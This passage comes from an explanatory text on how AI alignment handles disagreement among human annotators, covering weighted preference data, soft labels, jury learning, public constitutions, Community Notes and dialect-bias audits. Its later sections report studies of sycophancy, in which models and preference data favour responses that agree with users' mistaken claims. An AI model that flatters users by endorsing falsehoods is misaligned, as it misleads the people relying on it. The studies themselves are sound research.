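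### Weighting preference data by reliability

Reliability estimates can also change how a chatbot learns from comparisons. Ordinary DPO treats a response that won by three votes to two the same as one that won by five to nil. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) developed a method that treats them differently. They first use Dawid–Skene to estimate an error table for each annotator, with three possible answers (the first response, the second or a tie). This gives a probable winner for each pair, and they discard pairs classified as ties.

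The remaining pairs receive different weights in training. Huang and colleagues weight each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability and calculate the share supporting each response. From the two shares they compute the entropy, H, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes divide evenly. The training weight is:

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

Here tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. If λ is 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly divided pair has 0.50. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, almost the same as a tie.

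Huang and colleagues tested their method on two public datasets, with two small language models and three training algorithms. A model judge compared the trained models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. For a Llama model trained with DPO on one dataset, the win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate was 42.5% without the Dawid–Skene step and 45.4% without the training weights. In this case, most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing the winners differently and discarding more ties. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% in this dataset and to 32% in the other.

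Not all results improved. On the same prompts, the other model's win rate with DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest improvement, from 6.1% to 26.1%, came in a training run that had gone badly wrong, and the result was still below the 36.9% that the model had scored before any of this training. One dataset lacked annotator identities, so the researchers used each label's position in the record instead, and a "reliable annotator" in that dataset may have been several people. In the other dataset, many of the lowest reliability scores belonged to annotators who had labelled very few pairs.

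Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers in a pool that likes long ones will disagree with that summary and get a lower reliability score, so the method would give less weight to a real preference, as if it were carelessness. The company should therefore retest low-scoring annotators before giving their choices less weight.

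## Keeping disagreement in the data and letting groups set the rules

Suppose seven annotators label a reply "harmful" and three label it "acceptable". A majority vote records "harmful", just as it would if all ten had agreed. Choosing one winner among several chatbot responses also loses information, because people may find more than one acceptable.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for such cases in Malaysia. A chatbot asked when the country became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Twenty Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing only one would have discarded a response that most of its raters accepted.

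People accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, which is close to the 79% the study found. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but the 79% doesn't show that cultural differences were the reason.

Majority labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which a toxic-comment classifier scored 0.95 on a common performance measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 once the researchers properly counted labels from people outside the majority.

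### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep the disagreement is a *soft label*, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer. The reply above would get 0.7 for "harmful" and 0.3 for "acceptable". If the classifier gives it a probability p of being harmful, the two kinds of label produce different losses:

hard-label loss = −log p

soft-label loss = −0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

| Classifier's probability of "harmful" | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
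|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With the hard label, raising p, the predicted probability of "harmful", always lowers the loss, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. The soft-label loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p). Training on the ten labels separately has the same effect, because the average of seven "harmful" losses and three "acceptable" losses is the soft-label loss.

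The filter still has to block the reply or show it, but the company can now choose how many people must find a reply harmful before it is blocked. In an app for children, the filter might block any reply that at least 30% of people would call harmful. Majority labels are a poor basis for such a filter because they record a reply with three "harmful" votes out of ten as acceptable.

A soft label from ten people is a rough estimate. If seven of ten say "harmful", the share in the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. A soft label also counts a slip as much as a considered minority view, so the company should first use retests and explanations to look for slips. Xu and Jurgens describe a compromise in which the model trains on both the winning label and the soft label, with the soft label used to discourage overconfidence on ambiguous items.

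### Predicting each annotator and choosing a jury

A soft label doesn't record who disagreed. If the three annotators who called the reply acceptable were the only ones who spoke its dialect, the company would want to know. An annotator-level model keeps this information by learning to predict each person's label.

Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. In one, a shared part of the model processes the text, and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's label. In the other, the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each annotator and combines it with its representation of the text. Annotators who label alike can have similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. This makes the design practical for thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items. Both designs use the classifier's usual loss, applied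 to each person's own label. The trained model can predict how every annotator would label a new reply.

Jury learning uses these predictions to let a developer choose whose opinions count. The developer decides how many seats on an imaginary jury go to each group. The software fills each group's seats with annotators picked at random from that group in the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

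Suppose the model predicts that 75% of religious annotators and 25% of the others would call a joke about religion harmful. On a jury of twelve with two religious members, the expected number of "harmful" votes is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. With eight religious members, it is 6 + 1 = 7, which is a majority, so the joke is blocked.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the make-up of juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the juries implied by a large toxicity dataset, theirs had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. This changed 14% of the classifications. The annotator-level model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. It also predicted the combined labels better, with an average error of 0.27 points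 instead of 0.41.

The 14% figure is evidence that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The model predicted the votes of jurors who never saw the comments, and its errors could be larger for groups with few annotators in the dataset. Giving such a group many more seats also makes the verdict depend heavily on predictions about a few people. Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals to try to avoid treating groups as uniform, which makes sense because demographic traits usually explain little.

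The software can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. A moderator can use this to see how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition, but a developer could use it to find a jury that gives a convenient answer. Gordon and colleagues say the method represents progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

### Does keeping every rating make a chatbot safer?

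Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement between raters affect a trained chatbot. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Some responses were offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

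The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. If women were evenly split on whether a response was toxic, about 45% of men would call it toxic. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% greater for Black participants than for White ones, and 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals. The two countries did not clearly differ on any of the five scales. People within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 among women, men, liberals, conservatives, and White and Black participants.

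The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

To compare groups, the researchers used equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

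The choice of judge could favour one side in these comparisons. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses than liberal and White participants had, so the groups probably had different standards. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied its own standard to every model, so its scores don't show which model conservative or Black users would find more emotionally aware. Two human experts agreed with 85% of its scores on 50 responses, but that check was too small to rule out a bias towards one group's standard.

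The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Approximate number | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

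Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, but it also supplied about three times as many ratings. The unanimous set had only about a twentieth as many ratings as the full data. Having less data could therefore partly explain the poor results of these two methods.

But data size probably doesn't explain everything, because averaging also left only one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting probably did worse partly because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so majority voting often amounted to picking one person's rating, and the two methods had similar results. An average uses all three ratings, but it also removes the disagreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority voting when a few people use a detailed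 scale, but weak evidence that preserving disagreement itself makes a chatbot safer.

Five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than binary ones (0.242 compared with 0.198). However, the researchers made the binary data by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which also made the binary dataset smaller. People asked a yes/no question might answer differently.

The training algorithm made a larger difference than the scale. When the researchers trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020. All these comparisons reward milder answers, and none measured whether the trained chatbots represented a wider range of views.

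### Pooling two groups into one score

Ordinary reward models have trouble representing a range of views because they give each response a single score. Suppose one group, 80% of annotators, chooses response A over response B 90% of the time, and the remaining 20% choose A only 10% of the time. Overall, annotators choose A 74% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). The reward model scores A about 1.05 points higher than B, just as it would if every annotator chose A 74% of the time. A chatbot trained on these scores will learn to favour A for everyone, although the smaller group would choose B 90% of the time.

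With more than two responses, the scores can also contradict the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when choices depend on something missing from the data, such as the annotator's group, a standard reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a response's Borda count is its average share of wins against the others.

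Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives:

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first response | Reward model's prediction |
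|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never decided to use this voting rule, and the result depends on which responses annotators happened to see. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Annotators who want A to win can also manipulate the result by pretending to prefer C to B.

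Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response. A wide range may mean people are judging by different standards. They tested this on data in which some choices were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Favouring responses whose scores were acceptable even at the low end of the range made the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. But a wide range doesn't show which groups disagree, so the company would still need to record who made each choice.

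### What a chatbot could do with disagreement

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims for a chatbot that respects differing views. It could present the range of views people hold, answer from a particular perspective when asked, or give each answer as often as people in some population do. Each aim needs its own test. For example, a chatbot that changes its answer when told a user is religious may only be repeating a stereotype.

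The third aim extends soft labels. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the answer shares from about 1,500 American opinion poll questions. On one question, 53.8% of people called education spending a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. Before training, the average distance between the model's answer shares and people's was 0.22 across the dataset, where 0 would be a perfect match. After training, it was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

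Training on answer shares also had side effects. When Jo trained another copy of the model on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show where contestants guess popular survey answers, the copy lost some of its creative ability. Jo tested only one small model, so these results don't show how larger chatbots would respond.

A model can match the overall population exactly and still be seriously wrong about the groups within it. In an invented example by Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall share of 50% exactly. A company that wants its chatbot to represent both groups has to test it on each group separately.

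### Letting the public write the rules

Groups can also set the rules instead of deciding individual labels. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, makes this possible because it relies on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and a model judge uses them to choose between responses.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults helped write a constitution for an AI model. They voted on proposed rules through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected widely supported statements, grouped similar ones by hand, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's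 own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people.

The model trained on the public constitution did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. The publicly trained model was a research model, but in 2024 Anthropic added the project's principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 products.

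*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers, but warns that this process is a kind of majority rule. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution, so we can't tell from the lower bias score which of the public's principles made a difference, or whether the researchers' wording did.

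For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than propose rules, then compared their choices with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. Three of the four responses were written to reflect different opinions, which widens the choice in a similar way to the method Zhang and colleagues recommend. The resulting dataset contains 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts, according to HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*.

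A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on how the model interpreted the Model Spec, which leaves many cases open. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, which may have raised the agreement.

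OpenAI then used a researcher and an automated system to look for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' views. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists clearer wording on political content among the adopted changes, and tailored political content and erotica among those OpenAI rejected. The reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

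In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the participants' criteria for a good response in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

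The researchers tested both versions on new responses to 140 prompts, with 982 participants. In each version, people preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores also put pairs of responses in the same order as the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, with almost no difference between the versions. Dropping the conflicting criteria therefore hardly affected predictions of the average opinion, but this test couldn't measure how much it disadvantaged people with minority views.

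Even the full version's scoring method favours criteria that many people have rated. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. This puts participants' own criteria at a disadvantage because nobody else rated them.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

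A simple vote on the rules lets a large group overrule a small one. Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B support one proposed rule, while 70% of group A and 65% of group B support another. If the groups are equally large, both rules have 67.5% support. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes max-min agreement, which ranks each proposal by its support in the group that supports it least. Under this method, the second rule would win by 65% to 40%.

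Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social media platform X, looks for similar agreement without asking people which group they belong to. Any user who meets certain activity requirements can write notes about misleading posts and rate other people's notes. X launched the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe its algorithm in *Birdwatch*. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

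predicted rating = general mood + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. If people with one viewpoint like a note and their usual opponents don't, the last term accounts for the difference. If both sides like it, the note gets a high helpfulness score. The algorithm finds whatever division best explains how people vote. Nobody defines the viewpoints as liberal or conservative in advance, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains.

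To see how this differs from an average, suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have a viewpoint of −1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0, and the first two terms add up to 0.2 for everyone. All the +1 raters find note A helpful and all the −1 raters find it unhelpful. Note B gets "helpful" ratings from 80% of each side. Both notes have 80% approval, but a simplified version of the calculation separates them:

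| | Predicted for +1 raters | Predicted for −1 raters | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, so only note B would appear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives this threshold and explains that the real algorithm penalizes extreme values. The penalty is five times as strong for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so a note needs clear support from both sides to get a high score.

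Wojcik and colleagues found that most notes in the early data were highly polarised. They preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, because bad notes could harm the community and the platform's reputation. An accurate note may therefore never appear if one side rejects it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the algorithm also uses only one viewpoint dimension, to avoid fitting chance patterns. A note could win support across the main political divide and still anger a religious minority. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that YouTube has nevertheless adopted the idea in a similar feature.

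If the company used this approach for its filter, the result would depend on how it handled disagreements between religious and non-religious annotators. If it blocked only the jokes that both groups called harmful, it would let through insults that only religious people notice. Showing only the jokes that both groups accept would let either group block a joke.

### The case for one standard

All these methods make decisions more complicated, and there are good reasons to prefer a single label. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining judgements is useful when a system has to choose one action. A clear rule also gives annotators and users the same standard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public document as a reference point for understanding and criticising the company's decisions. A user would find it harder to challenge the predicted votes of a simulated jury.

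Keeping disagreement in the data can also weaken a safety filter. If two out of ten annotators accept a reply with working instructions for making a poison, they have probably missed something, and a soft label of 0.8 would teach the filter to be less certain about dangerous replies. Experts may also know about risks that the public can't see in a single example, such as someone using many harmless-looking political messages to manipulate voters.

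Supporters of pluralism can reply that using a single label also favours some people's views, but less openly. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree about what counts as toxic, so somebody has to choose whose views it follows. With a majority vote, that choice depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. If the company keeps the individual labels, it can still filter strictly by blocking replies that even a small share of people consider harmful.

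The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The company can use the written rule and expert knowledge to decide whether a poison recipe is dangerous, and it should use one label for it. But neither settles how offensive a joke about religion has to be before the filter blocks it, so for such replies the company should keep every annotator's label, publish the rule it uses to reach a decision and report how often that rule overrides each group. If it later changes its mind about whose views should count, it can recalculate the final labels without paying anyone to label the replies again.

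## Testing human labels for bias

Comparing annotators with one another shows where they differ, but it can't reveal an error they all make. Each annotator's rating of a reply contains the value the company wants to measure and the bias the annotators share. Subtracting one rating from another cancels these out and leaves only personal biases and occasion errors.

Comparing groups of annotators can show that their labels differ, but not which group is right. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that teenagers and young adults generally underestimated hate, while middle-aged and older people overestimated it. The paper suggests that younger people may be used to toxic language on social media. But a gap between age groups alone could mean that the younger annotators are too lenient, that the older ones are too strict, or that both groups are wrong.

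### What to compare the labels with

To find a shared bias, the company needs a reference from outside the group:

| Reference | Invented example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pair | Annotators judge the same comment in two dialects | The dialect should not affect the label, and nothing else that matters has changed |
| Measured outcome | A chemist tests whether two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas | The outcome is what the label was meant to predict, and the measurement is sound |
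| Different population | Muslims label jokes about Islam that the general pool has already labelled | The second group doesn't share the bias, and its judgement should count |
| Explicit rule | An expert checks labels against the written rule on threats | The rule is right, and clear enough to settle the case |

A measured outcome, such as the weight of the ox in Plymouth, is the most convincing reference when there is one. But some outcomes depend on human judgement too. If annotators score job applications, an employer could compare the scores with later performance reviews, but the managers who write the reviews may share the annotators' prejudices. The employer would also have no reviews of the applicants it turned down.

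*ModelCitizens* (2025) is an example of using a different population. Its 828 annotators supplied 40,000 labels for posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Half of the labels came from members of the group a post was about, and half from other people. All the annotators judged whether the post would be toxic to that group, which its members are obviously better placed to judge. Group members are a weaker reference for other questions, such as whether a post breaks the law.

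### A counterfactual test

Suppose the company also wants to filter users' comments, and suspects that its annotators judge African American English too harshly. It takes a set of comments in standard American English and asks people who speak both dialects to rewrite them in African American English without changing the meaning. Each version of the set gets 1,000 independent ratings. In this invented test, 31% of the ratings of the African American English version are "harmful", compared with 22% for the standard version.

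The gap is 9 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the company repeated the test, is:

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 5 to 13 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

This calculation treats the ratings as unrelated to one another. In practice, the company would probably use fewer comments and ask each annotator to judge many of them. If it used 50 comments, with 20 people rating each version, there would still be 1,000 ratings per version, but the result would be less certain:

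| What the calculation allows for | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated ratings per version | 2.0 points | 5 to 13 points |
| Only 50 comments | 2.8 points | 3 to 15 points |
| Only 50 comments, and only 20 annotators per version | 4.2 points | 1 to 17 points |

Repeating comments widens the interval because dialect may matter a lot for some comments and hardly at all for others. The company should calculate one gap for each comment and treat the 50 gaps as its data. With 20 ratings per version, chance alone would give these gaps a standard deviation of about 14 points. If their actual standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error of the average gap is 20/√50, or 2.8 points. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used the same approach. It collected 144,402 responses from 19 language models, but its main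 dialect test compared averages for just 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages.

Having each annotator rate many comments widens the interval further if one panel of 20 rates all the standard comments and another rates all the rewritten ones, because one strict annotator then affects 50 ratings on the same side of the comparison. If the share of comments called harmful varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the panels adds a standard error of √(10²/20 + 10²/20), or 3.2 points. Combined with the earlier standard error of 2.8 points, the total is √(2.8² + 3.2²), or 4.2 points.

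The company can avoid most of this second problem by giving each annotator half of the comments in one dialect and the rest in the other. A strict annotator then raises both percentages. No annotator should see both versions of the same comment, because they might guess the purpose of the test and adjust their answers.

Even a precisely measured gap doesn't show which percentage is right. The annotators may be too harsh on African American English, too lenient on standard English, or both. The test also can't detect a bias against something that appears in both versions, such as a swear word.

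### Dialect and hate-speech labels

Interest in this kind of bias grew after Sap, Card and colleagues published *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They took two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers, used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, and compared the estimates with crowdworkers' labels. The estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with "abusive" in another of about 100,000.

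These correlations don't prove that the annotators were biased, because the tweets in African American English may have differed in content as well as dialect. This is a particular concern for the smaller collection, whose creators found tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. When Sap and colleagues later compared dialects in other collections, they acknowledged that they were assuming the average tweet was no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

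The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of White users. The second classifier's error rates for the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The crowdworkers' labels determined which tweets counted as inoffensive, so these were mistakes even by their standard. The classifiers had probably learned to treat words common in the dialect as signs of abuse.

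The strongest evidence about the annotators themselves came from an experiment on 1,351 tweets. Separate groups of annotators judged the same tweets with no extra information, with a note about the dialect, or with instructions to consider the author's likely race. In 42.5% of answers about tweets in African American English, annotators with no extra information said the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% with the note about dialect and 30.1% with the instructions about race. When annotators said whether a tweet offended them personally, only the instructions about race made a clear difference.

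The experiment is good evidence that context changes labels, because the tweets were the same, but it is weaker evidence that the lower figures were more accurate. Workers who learned which dialect the tweets were in may have understood them better, but some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were White, so the study can't show how often speakers of the dialect would have found the tweets offensive.

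A second 2019 study, described in the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English.

### When the two versions differ in other ways

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, applied the dialect test to reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and used software rules to convert all the text from standard English into African American English. They then checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them.

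The reward models also gave the converted responses lower scores than the originals. But for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models clearly favoured the standard version, nine favoured the African American English version, and two showed no clear preference.

One possible explanation is that many of the models gave lower scores to translations. The standard English text was the original in the software-made pairs but generally the translation in the human-written pairs. Speakers of African American English had rated the software's sound-based spelling changes at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward wording may have lowered the scores. The human-written test also had a weakness, because the reward models scored those texts without a prompt, and developers normally use the models with one. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on the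 converted texts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give lower scores because of the dialect itself.

*RATE* (2024) describes a way to detect unwanted changes when a language model rewrites a response. The model changes one feature, such as sentiment, then rewrites the result to change it back. If nothing else changed, a reward model should score the final texts much like the originals. In the paper's tests the scores shifted, so the rewriting had altered other features too. A company that relies on such rewrites could compare the first rewrite with the second, because the same model produced both.

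### Auditing labels by regression

Writing good pairs takes time, and the company already has 1,000 labelled replies. A regression audit uses existing labels to estimate how strongly a feature predicts them when other features stay the same. Suppose that annotators labelled 45% of replies with slang as harmful, compared with 18% of the others. Separating the replies that contain threats changes the picture:

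| | Labelled harmful, with slang | Labelled harmful, without slang |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a threat | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Replies without a threat | 18 of 120 (15%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| All replies | 90 of 200 (45%) | 144 of 800 (18%) |

The overall gap is 27 points, but the gap is zero among replies with threats and 5 points among the rest. Most of the overall gap exists because the invented replies with slang contain threats more often.

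With many features, such a table would have too many rows, so researchers fit an equation instead:

P(harmful) = σ(α + β × slang + γ × threat + …)

"Slang" and "threat" are each 1 if the reply contains them and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which also appears in the Bradley–Terry model, turns any number into a probability. The number β measures how strongly slang predicts the label among replies that are alike in the other listed features. If β is zero, slang makes no difference to the prediction.

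The audit can still give the wrong answer in two ways. If the company leaves out a feature that often accompanies slang, such as insults, the estimated effect of slang will include the effect of that feature. The audit can also miss bias if the same annotators decide which replies contain threats. Annotators who distrust slang may see threats that aren't there, and their bias will then be counted as an effect of the threats.

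### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a regression audit to investigate sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted this equation to people's choices:

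P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature, and each α is the strength of that feature's effect. The method initially assumes that every effect is close to zero, and estimates a larger effect only if the data support it.

The equation correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen.

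Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions to test what happens when agreement and truth conflict. Crowdworkers chose between a response that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Because the claims were false, the workers' choices could be checked against the facts. But the workers weren't the people who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes show that people can prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth, rather than that they like to hear their own views repeated.

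The regression can't tell whether agreeing with the user was the wrong thing to do. A user who says that Paris is the capital of France deserves agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each response agreed with it. For each dataset, they calculated:

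gap = share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more − share in which it agreed less

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about morality or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

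Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had audited, the gap in favour of agreement was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Some of the preference they found may therefore have been reasonable, since it favoured responses that agreed with users who were right. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to justify, because the preference for agreement was strongest where the user was wrong.

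The language model's judgements matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples, so its errors probably don't explain the whole pattern. Differences between single cells are less certain. The researchers reported every cell with more than 100 comparisons, and in a cell with barely more than 100, a gap of −2.3 points could easily be due to chance. The gaps also don't account for other differences between responses, such as length.

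### Finding preferences nobody expected

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features in advance, so they could not discover a preference they hadn't thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features in the data. It has three steps:

1. **Find how the responses differ.** Software converts each response into an embedding that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract response B's list from response A's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable parts. It has 32 parts, or features, and uses about four for each pair.
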